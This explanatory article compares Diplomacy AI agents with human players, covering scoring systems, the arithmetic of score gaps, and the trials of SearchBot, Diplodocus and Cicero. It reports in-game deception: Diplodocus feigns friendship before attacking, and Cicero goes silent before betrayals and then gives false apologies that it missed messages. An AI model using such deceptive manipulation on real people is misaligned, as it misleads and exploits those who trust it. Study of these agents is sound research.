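# How frontier AI models score against human players in Diplomacy

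## The game, its scoring systems and what a gap in average score means

Diplomacy, designed by Allan B. Calhamer, is a board game for seven players set in Europe before the First World War. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one country, negotiates with the other six, and tries to take a majority of the map's key provinces. People play it at home, in tournaments and on websites such as webDiplomacy. Computer scientists have used it to test artificial intelligence for decades because, unlike chess and Go, it requires players to cooperate with their rivals, whose help they nearly always need to win.

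Two kinds of AI program have played Diplomacy. Some, such as Meta's Cicero, were built only to play the game, and several of these have played full games against people. The others are general-purpose language models, the kind behind chat assistants, which have mostly played against one another. The result of any comparison with human players depends on how the final position is scored and which humans are included.

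### The rules

The sixth edition of the official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), lists seven countries, or powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Players draw them at random, and nothing else in the game depends on chance. The map has 34 provinces that are supply centres. Russia starts with four centres and four units (armies or fleets), every other power starts with three centres and three units, and 12 centres start without an owner. A power may keep as many units as it owns centres, so capturing a centre from a rival raises its own limit by one and lowers the rival's by one.

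A game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. The players negotiate for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They may talk in private, lie, threaten or sign written agreements, but no agreement is binding. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and all the players reveal their orders at once. After the Fall turn, each power takes any centre its units occupy, then builds or removes units to match the number of centres it owns. A power that owns 18 centres after a Fall turn wins outright, which is called a solo. Otherwise, the surviving players can agree to a draw, or the game can end at a set year or time.

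Players can order a unit to hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. For example, a fleet in the North Sea can carry an English army from London to Norway in one turn, unless an enemy drives the fleet out.

Support decides most fights. Suppose a German army holds in Burgundy and France orders its army in Marseilles to move there. Every unit has a strength of 1, and an attacker needs more strength than the defender, so the attack fails. If France also orders its army in Gascony, which borders Burgundy, to support the move, that army stays put and adds its strength to the attack. With 2 against 1, the army from Marseilles enters Burgundy, and the German army must retreat to a free neighbouring province or leave the board.

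Germany had two ways to prevent this. A second German army in Munich could have supported the one in Burgundy, making the contest a standoff at 2 against 2. Or any hostile unit could have attacked Gascony from a province other than Burgundy. Even if that attack failed, it would have cut the support and returned the contest to 1 against 1.

The supporting unit can belong to another player, so players negotiate for support. A player with only one unit near a target can get the second point of strength from a neighbour, if the neighbour agrees and then actually writes the order. In one of the rulebook's examples, the Russian player falsely promises to leave Prussia and orders the army there to hold, so the German army trying to enter can't move, and neither can the German fleet behind it.

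*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an average of 26 valid orders per unit, so a power with ten units has about 140 trillion possible combinations of orders each turn. Because all players move at once, the best strategy may also have to include some randomness so that opponents don't learn to predict it.

### Full-press and no-press

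Players call written or spoken messages "press". Full-press Diplomacy allows free negotiation. No-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, allows no messages at all.

Full-press play tests whether a player can propose a plan that suits both sides, judge who is lying, and keep six private conversations consistent with each other and with the board. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages a game. Tactics also matter in full-press play. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero's play, observes that some people focus on aggressive tactics and others on alliances. A good full-press score could come from either strength, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

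In no-press play, players cannot talk to each other. They still need tactics, and *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) points out that they also have to model how opponents will behave. For instance, an unrequested support order for a neighbour's unit can work as an offer of alliance if the neighbour reads it that way.

DORA, an agent that learned by playing against copies of itself without human games to imitate, shows how much depends on such shared habits. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy but averaged only 13% against people in the seven-player no-press game, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper attributes this kind of failure to conventions, since people use a small subset of the many possible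 ways to cooperate and self-play won't necessarily arrive at the same ones. No-press therefore tests how well an agent fits in with human players as well as how well it calculates.

### Purpose-built agents, general-purpose models and harnesses

A purpose-built agent is one trained or engineered for Diplomacy. The developers of Cicero, the best-known example, took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and trained it further on messages from 40,408 webDiplomacy games. A separate planning module predicts what the other players will do, based on the board and the conversation so far, and chooses Cicero's own moves. The language model then writes messages that fit those moves, and a set of filters discards messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much. SearchBot, the no-press agent that Gray and colleagues built, has no language component. It imitates the orders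 of human players and improves on them by searching one turn ahead.

A general-purpose model is a language model that was not trained specifically for Diplomacy. It only reads and writes text, so to play it needs a harness, the software that describes the board to it, carries its messages to the other players and turns its replies into legal orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes one such harness. For each unit, it lists the nearest enemies, the nearest supply centres and the shortest paths to them. The prompt also contains every legal move, the orders of earlier turns and a private diary. If a model fails to answer within 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness tries again and then uses a default, which for a unit is to hold still. Models had 6% to 14% of their orders rejected, even though the prompt listed every legal move.

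A score in this setting depends on both the model and the harness, including its prompts. Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model, played France against other language models and won 3 of 10 games. After Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts to push for attack, the same model won 9 of 10.

The same study uses a fixed-opponent benchmark, in which the model being tested plays France for 20 games and copies of Devstral-Small always play the other six powers. Negotiation affects the results here too. With negotiation, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by a negligible 0.65 points on the benchmark's own scale (p = 0.79), but without it, o3 led by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). Duffy and colleagues suspect that when o3 could negotiate, its good relations with its neighbours slowed its expansion. No human took part in either test, so the results don't measure how far o3 is from human players.

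### From a final position to a score

Calhamer's rules reward total victory, and there is little dispute about how to score a solo. Most of the difficulty is in scoring games that end without one. Draws are common among experienced players, who tend to band together against anyone who approaches 18 centres. Brandon Fogel argued in "To Whom Tribute Is Due", a 2020 essay in the hobby magazine Diplomacy World, that players at the same board who disagree about the value of an unfinished game "aren't playing the same game".

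Gray and colleagues name two scoring systems as the most common. Draw-size scoring looks only at how the game ended. As *Tournament Scoring* (2020) sets it out, a solo takes all the points, and in a draw the surviving players split them equally. If k players survive, then

- score of each survivor = 1/k
- score of each eliminated player = 0

Sum-of-squares scoring also gives a solo everything. In a draw it divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's centre count. If Cᵢ is the number of centres that player i owns, then

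- score of player i = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

In a drawn game where the seven powers finish with 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 centres, the squares of their centre counts are 144, 64, 36, 16, 9, 1 and 0, which add up to 270. Sum-of-squares scoring therefore gives the leader 144/270, or 53.3%, and second place 64/270, or 23.7%. The table compares these results with those under draw-size scoring and Tribute, a system Fogel proposed in his essay. Tribute gives one point per centre, splits 66 points among the survivors, and then transfers one point from each other survivor to the leader for every centre the leader holds above six.

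| Final centres | Square | Sum-of-squares | Draw-size | Tribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 53.3% | 16.7% | 53% |
| 8 | 64 | 23.7% | 16.7% | 13% |
| 6 | 36 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 5.9% | 16.7% | 9% |
| 3 | 9 | 3.3% | 16.7% | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4% | 16.7% | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Draw-size scoring gives the power with a single centre more than a seventh of the points, while sum-of-squares scoring gives it almost nothing. A cautious program that always survived but never grew would score respectably under draw-size scoring and very poorly under sum-of-squares. The scoring system also affects how people play. Fogel notes a common complaint about sum-of-squares scoring, that players with three centres or fewer have little left to play for and often turn to considerations outside the game. Average scores from different systems are therefore not comparable, even for the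 same player.

Under sum-of-squares scoring, the value of a given number of centres depends on how the rest are spread. Twelve centres earn 63.7% if the others finish with 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, but only 37.3% if two rivals hold 11 each. The score also jumps at 18 centres, which is a solo win. A leader with 17 centres, facing rivals on 9 and 8, scores 66.6% in a draw but 100% with one more centre, so turning a few such draws into solo wins can raise a player's average considerably.

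Published figures are not all scored the same way. In SearchBot's games against people on webDiplomacy, the human host of each game chose the scoring system, so SearchBot's average combines scores from whichever systems the hosts chose. *DipLLM* (2025), which presents a language model fine-tuned for Diplomacy, reports sum-of-squares scores along with the share of games in which the agent won, held the most centres, survived or was eliminated. Duffy and colleagues use a Game Score that adds the year in which a power was eliminated or the game ended to the number of centres it held at that point. A winner also gets the number of years left before the limit. A power eliminated in 1910 gets 1910, and one that survives to a 1925 limit with ten centres gets 1935. Because these scores don't divide a fixed total among the players, the arithmetic below doesn't apply to them.

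### What one AI among six humans implies

The average-score gap is a model's mean score minus the mean score of a stated group of human players under the same scoring system. When the group is the model's own opponents, the gap can be calculated from the model's score alone.

Both draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring divide a fixed pot of points among the players, as *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) notes in its account of webDiplomacy's rules. Treat the pot as 1. Suppose that an AI plays a series of games, each against six humans, and averages s. The humans share the remaining 1 − s, six ways. Writing h for their average score:

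- s + 6h = 1, so h = (1 − s)/6
- gap: s − h = (7s − 1)/6
- ratio: s/h = 6s/(1 − s)

| AI's mean score | Human opponents' mean | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7% | −16.7 | 0 |
| 10% | 15.0% | −5.0 | 0.67 |
| 14.3% | 14.3% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 13.3% | +6.7 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 12.5% | +12.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 10.0% | +30.0 | 4 |

An AI that averages 25% scores exactly double its opponents' average of 12.5%. "More than double the human average" is therefore the same claim as "above 25%", but it sounds more impressive because every point the AI gains comes out of the humans' share. Meta AI used the "more than 2x" wording for Cicero, whose 25.8% average implies the 12.4% its developers report for its opponents.

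The gap between an AI and its opponents can range from −16.7 points, if the AI scores nothing in every game, to +100, if it gets the full score in every game. A gap of −10 points is therefore a very poor result (a mean score of about 5.7%), while a gap of +10 requires a mean of only 22.9%.

The formulas are for games with exactly one AI and six humans. With two copies of the AI at the table, the first equation becomes 2s + 5h = 1. The human mean is taken over seats, so someone who plays 50 games counts 50 times as much as someone who plays once.

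The same equation describes the gap between one program and six others when no humans play. Gray and colleagues ran many tests of this form, with one agent of type A against six of type B. An agent identical to its opponents should average 14.3%, so type A's score measures its strength relative to type B. In Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a 2025 project, 18 language models took turns playing, and models filled all seven seats. In such games, the average over all seats under a fixed-pot system is always 14.3%, however well the models play.

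### Three human yardsticks

Writers on Diplomacy agents compare the agents' scores with at least three human baselines. One is the opponents' average, (1 − s)/6, where s is the AI's average score and the opponents are the people who played in the same games. Another is the equal share, 1/7 or 14.3%, which the average player would earn if all seven seats were interchangeable. The hardest to obtain is the expert's average, which is the score a player with a documented strong record would earn in the AI's seat against the same opponents.

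The opponents' average score is often confused with the equal share, which is one-seventh of the total. Gray and colleagues report that SearchBot averaged 26.6%, and they compare this with a "human mean" of 14.3% because each game has seven players. That figure is the equal share, which is what people average when only people play. The humans who faced SearchBot must have averaged about 12.2%, since the bot took more than its seventh. SearchBot's lead is 12.3 points over the equal share and 14.4 points over its opponents' average. The difference between these leads is modest here, but it grows with the agent's score.

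Confusing either figure with the expert's average is a more serious mistake. Suppose an AI averages 25% on a website with many casual players, which is 12.5 points above its opponents' average and 10.7 above the equal share. If a strong tournament player would average 30% in the same seat against the same field, the AI is 5 points short of expert level. Its lead over its opponents could not have shown this, because experts also beat such a field by a wide margin.

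A bot can score far above its average opponent but have little or no lead over the strongest players. This happened in the no-press tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues ran in 2022 for their agent Diplodocus. The tournament had 200 games, each with one bot and six humans, and its 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. A baseline agent called BRBot averaged 23% over 50 games, which left its opponents with an average of 12.8%. BRBot therefore led them by about 10 points, or a factor of about 1.8. Three humans still rated above it, with averages of 25%, 22% and 22%, so BRBot's average was between 2 points below and 1 point above theirs.

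Those human averages are an imperfect stand-in for the expert's average. The three players stand out because they did well in this tournament, which reflects luck as well as skill. The 25% comes from only 13 games. The 22% from the player with 57 games is more reliable, and another regular, with 51 games, averaged 17%. The players also faced different opponents and drew different powers, some of which start in better positions. To correct for these differences, the tournament used a version of Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from results and the strength of the opponents. This version also adjusted for the power each player drew. These adjustments explain how two players averaging 22% could rate above an agent averaging 23%.

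An expert's average score falls as the opponents get stronger, and in a game among seven equal experts it is 14.3%. An AI that averaged 14.3% against six experts would be playing at their level, while one that averaged 25% against beginners might not be. The expert average also depends on the scoring system, the press rules and the time limits. A model that only plays France should be compared with experts playing France.

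Ranks also depend on who else played. SearchBot placed 17th of 901 no-press players on webDiplomacy's Ghost-Rating, a rating system related to Elo, and Cicero finished in the top 10% of league participants who had played more than one game. A rank is better evidence of expert-level play than a multiple of the opponents' average score, because strong players appear on the same list. The strength of that evidence depends on how many experts were on the list and how often they played.

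## Live online games between purpose-built agents and human players

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Meta entered three Diplomacy agents in online games against people. SearchBot and Diplodocus played no-press games, and Cicero played full-press. Each game had one agent and six humans, so the results directly measure the gap between an AI's average score and its opponents'. This makes them the historical reference for judging later systems. All three agents averaged close to 26%, about twice their opponents' average, though under quite different conditions.

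| | SearchBot | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low | Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | None | None | None | Full |
| Games against people | 116 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Time per turn | Mostly 24 hours | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| End of the game | Win or agreed draw | Random, from 1909 | Random, from 1909 | After 1908 |
| Agent's average | 26.6% ± 3.2 | 27% ± 4 | 26% ± 4 | 25.8% |
| Opponents' average | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
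| Gap in points | 14.4 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 13.4 |

The opponents' averages for SearchBot and Diplodocus come from the formula for one AI among six humans, while Cicero's developers reported the average for its opponents. The ± figures are one standard error, and the range within two standard errors of a reported average should contain the true average about 95% of the time.

### SearchBot

SearchBot starts from a "blueprint", a neural network that Gray and colleagues trained to imitate human orders in 46,148 webDiplomacy games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. The network also estimates each power's final sum-of-squares score from any position.

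The blueprint is not a strong player by itself, so SearchBot looks for something better every turn. It begins by listing the likeliest sets of orders for each power, usually five for every unit the power has, which gives a power with four units 20 candidates. It then picks one candidate per power and plays the game forward for two or three turns, with the blueprint choosing everyone's orders, and estimates the final scores from there. Each candidate builds up a total called regret, which records how much better it would have done than the power's current mix of candidates:

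- new regret = old regret + candidate's score − average score of the current mix

In the next round, each power chooses among its candidates in proportion to their total regret, ignoring any with a negative total. After 256 to 4,096 rounds, SearchBot plays a set of orders drawn from its own final mix. This method, called regret matching, had already worked in poker. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is proven to converge to an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone, but this isn't guaranteed in seven-player Diplomacy.

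In a sample calculation for Turkey's opening turn, the blueprint gave a 62% chance to the popular opening in which the army in Smyrna moves to Constantinople. Search cut this to 3% and mostly sent the army to Armenia, on Russia's border, because that move's expected score was slightly higher (13.8% against 12.8%).

SearchBot played 116 games under anonymous accounts over three months, winning 16, drawing 43 and losing 57. Most hosts had chosen draw-size scoring, although the developers had trained the agent for sum-of-squares. When they rescored the same games by sum-of-squares, its average score rose from 26.6% to 30.9% (± 3.5). Its opponents averaged 11.5% under that scoring, and its lead over them grew from 14.4 points to 19.4.

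The 26.6% is also an average over several versions of the agent, because Gray and colleagues fixed bugs and updated the model while the games were running. Results varied widely by power. SearchBot averaged 38% as England and 37% as Germany but 14.6% as Turkey, while people on the same site have historically averaged 18.2% as Turkey. But it played each power only 14 to 19 times, and these averages have standard errors of 6 to 10 points, so luck could explain much of the variation.

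To find out whether experts could learn to beat SearchBot, Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. In each game, one of them faced six copies of the same bot. Over 35 games per bot, their average score was 39.1% against DipNet, an earlier imitation agent, 22.5% against SearchBot's blueprint policy, which plays without search, and 5.7% against SearchBot itself. They scored against SearchBot only when playing France. Search accounted for about half of the drop in their score between DipNet and SearchBot. The format was harder for the humans than an ordinary game, since six copies of one program are likely to predict each other's moves well.

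SearchBot may still have had weaknesses that the experts failed to exploit. Gray and colleagues trained a program to beat a faster, weaker imitation of SearchBot, and it scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation. Training it against SearchBot itself would have taken too much computing time.

Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed a selection of the games. He gave SearchBot 9 out of 10 for a win as Germany, and 3 out of 10 for a game as Italy in which it kept switching between attacking Austria and leaving it alone. The developers noticed that late in the game, when one power was about to win unless the others united, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. In some of these positions, the orders that would have prevented the loss were not among the candidates it considered.

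### Diplodocus

Self-play without human data had left DORA out of step with human players. For Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but added a penalty for straying from human habits. The program treats each player as trying to maximise

- expected score − λ × (distance from human play)

The distance is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and λ is the price of each unit of distance. After enough rounds of calculation, the probability of choosing a set of orders is roughly proportional to

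- (probability that a human would choose it) × exp(expected score / λ)

Suppose humans choose plan A 90% of the time and plan B 10%, but B's expected score is 2 points higher. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives B a probability of 12%, barely above the human rate. With λ at 0.01 it gives 45%, and with λ at 0.001 it picks B almost every time.

Human players differ, so Diplodocus draws λ at random from a range between 0.0001 and 0.1 when it predicts the other players' orders. For its own orders it uses 0.0001, except on the opening turn. This lets it predict human-like play from others while choosing a strong reply for itself. The developers trained the two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, with different values of λ.

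Each version, DORA and BRBot played 50 games apiece in the tournament against 62 people. The organisers recruited players from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy, and paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude. The players knew that every game included a bot but not which power it was playing.

Each game ended at random, with a 20% chance of stopping at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance each year after that, so players couldn't plan a last-minute grab for centres. The contractor who ran the games didn't follow this rule in about the first 80 and ended many of them too early. Scoring was by sum of squares.

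Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and Diplodocus-Low 26%, more than any human who played at least three games. Two people averaged more, but one played two games and the other only one. The lead over the best regular players is uncertain. Diplodocus-High finished 5 points ahead of the regular who averaged 22% over 57 games, but that difference has a standard error of about 5 points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove Diplodocus better than the best humans, and claim only that it played at least at expert level within this group.

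Three experts also reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, but one called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional and another called it very weak. Each expert read a different set of seven games per agent, which may be too few to judge an agent by.

SearchBot and Diplodocus have nearly identical averages against people, but they are not necessarily equally strong. When Bakhtin and colleagues placed each agent in games with a fixed pool of other bots, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and SearchBot 7%. The pool may have favoured Diplodocus, since five of the eight bots in it used the same planning method, but the difference is very large. Against people, SearchBot earned its 26.6% playing whoever joined its games on webDiplomacy, while Diplodocus faced a recruited group that included experts.

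### How Cicero chooses its moves and messages

Cicero had to do everything Diplodocus did and also hold private conversations with the six other players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built its planning module by extending Diplodocus's method to account for what the players say to each other.

Cicero begins by predicting what the other players will do. A model trained on human games uses the board and the conversation to estimate what a person would do next. Then, for each of the other players, Cicero runs a version of Diplodocus's calculation for itself and that player, using only the messages the two have exchanged. It works in pairs because the conversations are private. If Cicero and Italy have agreed to attack Austria, the prediction for Austria must not assume that Austria knows.

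Cicero predicts what a player will do by weighing what the player has promised against what the player would gain by breaking the promise. The more the player would gain, the less the promise affects the prediction. Cicero has no lie detector for the messages it receives during a game.

To choose its orders, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of moves by the other six players. It gives more weight to combinations whose moves make sense together, because those players may be coordinating in conversations it can't see. It then picks the orders with the highest expected score after subtracting a small penalty for departing from what a human would do given the same conversation.

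Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe a position in which Cicero, playing France, has asked England to stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and withdraws its own fleet as promised. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% confidence and attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees on condition that France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

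Cicero then turns the plan into an "intent", which consists of the orders it plans to give and the orders it seeks from the recipient. For the recipient, it selects the move that helps Cicero most from those the recipient is likely to make or would benefit from. The language model writes a message to match this intent, using the board and the conversation as context. Because the intent contains Cicero's real plan for the turn, most of Cicero's messages are honest.

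The language model had to learn how messages relate to plans, but the human messages in its training data weren't labeled with plans, so Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues used another model to label each message with the orders it implied. They trained this labeling model only on exchanges where the players seemed to be telling the truth. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) adds that during play, the language model's input described the player it was writing for as being in roughly the top 20% by rating, so that it would imitate better players.

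Experts judged unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations. They found 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as notably better than an average human's, compared with 21% for the simpler model.

Several filters check each message before Cicero sends it:

- A group of 16 classifiers looks for nonsense. In a test on 362 messages, it caught 83% of the nonsensical ones.
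- Another filter removes messages that make the planned orders less likely. It caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, and removed 24% of all messages.
- A third estimates how a message would change everyone's moves and removes those that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as a warning to a neighbour it is about to attack. Experts preferred the messages it kept over those it removed 62% of the time.

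Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan at the end of the turn. Its filters miss some errors, and in games against people it occasionally contradicted its own plans or misdescribed the board.

### Cicero's 40 games

From 19 August to 13 October 2022, Cicero played in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy, where players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. It faced 82 people in 40 games under sum-of-squares scoring and sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game.

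Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues give no margin of error for Cicero's 25.8% average, but the results for Diplodocus allow a rough estimate. Diplodocus's averages had a standard error of about 4 points over 50 games. If Cicero's results varied as much from game to game, its standard error over 40 games would be about 4.5 points, and its true average could be anywhere from about 17% to 35%. Even the bottom of that range is above the equal share of 14.3%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain Cicero's lead over the field, though the size of that lead is much less certain.

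Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Some of these participants played only two or three games, so their average scores depend heavily on luck, and some may have finished above or below Cicero by chance. Cicero's second place among the 19 participants who played at least five games is more informative.

Cicero also won an eight-game tournament of 21 participants within the league. Players could enter up to six of the games, and the organisers ranked them by the average of their best three. This favoured frequent players, who could discard up to three bad results. Only six participants played five or more games, so the win adds little to the evidence from the league as a whole.

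### What "human-level" meant

The Cicero paper claims "human-level play" in its title and "strong human-level performance" in its text. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an online summary of the research, specifies that the result is for blitz Diplomacy. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that several conditions of the trial had helped the agent. One of the paper's authors, who had placed third in that year's North American championship, replied to him in the comments.

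Five-minute turns leave 50 seconds for each of six conversations, and a person must also read the board and enter orders. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suspect that this pressure helped Cicero pass as human, since rushed people make mistakes similar to Cicero's. They expect longer formats to be harder for an AI because players negotiate in more detail. Cicero also considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves. It did not model how they might affect its relationships with other players over a whole game, and a slower game would give opponents more time to notice this. SearchBot had mostly played with 24-hour turns, but it sent no messages.

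The fixed end date is more disputed. All of Cicero's games stopped after 1908, the eighth year. A power that starts with three centres would have to gain almost two a year to win outright by then, so many scores must have depended on who was ahead when time ran out. Mowshowitz argued that many people don't plan for an abrupt end until late in the game and find it hard to ignore long-term consequences that won't affect the score. He also thought a short game gave opponents less chance to punish the agent for poor long-term thinking.

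The author replied that the early end had hurt Cicero, because it handles endgame tactics well and would have gained from playing on until, for instance, 1910. He added that Diplodocus had won its tournament without a fixed end date. Mowshowitz accepted that the agent was probably good at endgames but expected most experts to be good at them too. He explained in the comments under his post that his concern was that a known end date changes how people play the earlier years.

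Neither of them had scores from full-press games with a later end, which could have settled the matter. The Diplodocus result is evidence against the idea that an agent needs a fixed end date to double its opponents' average. It doesn't show how well Cicero's negotiation would have worked in a longer game, because Diplodocus didn't negotiate.

Players in Cicero's games couldn't see each other's usernames, and nobody told them that a particular game included an AI, although webDiplomacy does notify its users that it takes part in AI research. Brown and colleagues withheld the AI's presence partly because, in an earlier no-press experiment, some people had tried to identify the agent to attack it. Disclosure might therefore have lowered Cicero's score for reasons unrelated to its skill.

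Secrecy also protected Cicero from players who might have learned its habits. Mowshowitz objected that people had no time to learn how the bot behaved, and that one-off games let players ignore their reputations. In regular face-to-face play, someone who betrays an ally may meet that person again next month. The trial measured how well Cicero plays among strangers who think it is human, and it could score differently against people who know it well.

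The strength of Cicero's opponents is harder to judge. Over its 40 games, 82 people filled the 240 opposing seats, so each person faced it about three times on average. Its second place out of 19 suggests that it was competitive with the league's regulars, but a group that small can't show where it would rank among the world's best players.

Mowshowitz also called Cicero's strategic engine "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy" after studying one video of a human playing against six bots. The author replied that experts generally considered the tactics and strategy extremely strong, perhaps expert level, and saw more room for improvement in the dialogue. He quoted one strong player's opinion that Diplodocus was the best gunboat player in existence or at least in the top five. Marginal Revolution's *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022) describes a video in which CaptainMeme, a professional Diplomacy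 player, similarly treated a blitz game against six bots as a game with six very good players.

Much of the argument was about a single turn. Mowshowitz thought that France, played by the bot, should have shipped an army from Picardy to London or Wales instead of fighting for Belgium. The author answered that France needed that army at home in case Germany attacked. He then consulted another expert, who thought landing in Wales was reasonable but preferred Belgium because capturing it would weaken France's main rival. Mowshowitz acknowledged that he had played only one tournament game, and he added the author's objections to his post.

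The author has the better case on tactics, because the no-press results and the experts he cites support him, while Mowshowitz was judging from one game. Mowshowitz's points about time limits and reputation are harder to dismiss because the trial never varied those conditions. His doubts about Cicero's long-term diplomacy are also consistent with the limitations the paper lists, and Wongkamjan (2024) later tested Cicero's negotiation separately from its tactics.

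### What strong players learned from the agents

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, described his experience with Diplodocus and Cicero in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour. He co-authored the Cicero paper, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also played against Diplodocus and can say what he changed in his own game. *AI Finds A Way* introduces both agents as superhuman, a stronger claim than either original paper makes.

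Diplodocus often ignored the priorities that experienced players learn. Germany usually relies on armies because it has long land borders, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets in the early years and used them to attack Scandinavia. This left its border with France weak. Most French players could have invaded but didn't, because they saw no threat in a Germany full of fleets. In another game, as England, Diplodocus gave up its entire homeland, and with it the ability to build new units, but later recaptured it and finished in a very strong position.

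Diplodocus could also mislead people without sending a message. In one game, it played Italy against Zijlstra's Austria and moved into one of his home centres, which gunboat players often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his. The support served no tactical purpose but looked like an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

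When Zijlstra is attacked in gunboat games, he now pushes towards areas that are easy to hold, mainly Scandinavia and Iberia, before protecting his home centres. He says this helped him match the bot's results for a long time in one tournament. He suspects that experienced players could raise their averages with the full German opening, but he still won't play it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in.

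His reluctance suggests that some of the gap in average score between Diplodocus and experienced players may come from a difference in appetite for risk, although Zijlstra's account doesn't show how much. An agent trained to maximise its expected score will accept a risky plan if the good outcomes outweigh the bad ones, while many people would accept a lower average for steadier results.

He noticed that Cicero sometimes went silent. Its developers had designed it to send messages that matched its plans, so it generally didn't lie about its next move. When it was about to betray someone, however, any honest message would have revealed the plan, so its filters rejected them all and it sent nothing. It could also go quiet after an ally turned down its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero.

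On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise and claim that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from its training data, where people often write such things after a silence. The apology worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't keep using it on the same person, and the other player would often continue the alliance. The excuse is easy to believe when a turn lasts five minutes. A game that ends in 1908 also gives players little time to stop believing it, and because usernames were hidden, they couldn't recognise Cicero by it in a later game. Zijlstra's account therefore gives some support to Mowshowitz's objections about reputation and short games, though it doesn't show how many points Cicero gained this way.

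## Controlled games that test where Cicero's score came from

Cicero outplayed people with an average score of 25.8%, but either its skill at choosing moves or its negotiation could have produced that result. A team led by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan at the University of Maryland tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 new games between people and Cicero and recorded what the players planned before they talked, what they promised and what they finally ordered.

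### The 24 games

The team recruited players from Diplomacy forums, including Discord and Reddit, and paid them at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Games typically stopped after 14 movement turns (seven game years), with ten minutes for each turn. The players knew they would face an AI but not which powers it controlled.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. But it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins about 1% of the time. Cicero won from 20% of its seats, compared with at most 6% for people. A win here probably means finishing with the most centres, since seven years leaves little time to reach 18.

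The paper gives no average placings or sum-of-squares scores, but it does give the average number of centres at the end of the game.

| Power | People | Cicero | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

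With each power weighted equally, Cicero averaged 6.0 centres and people averaged 3.3. The figures for individual powers are much less reliable, because people played France 14 times but England only five.

Cicero's lead in these games is not comparable with its lead in the webDiplomacy league, where one Cicero played against six people. These games averaged three people and four Ciceros each. Copies of the same program may anticipate and cooperate with each other more easily, which could account for some of Cicero's lead.

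### Lies, broken promises and persuasion

Players marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. They could mark anything they felt was deceptive, including hedging about an alliance. They also guessed which of their opponents were AI.

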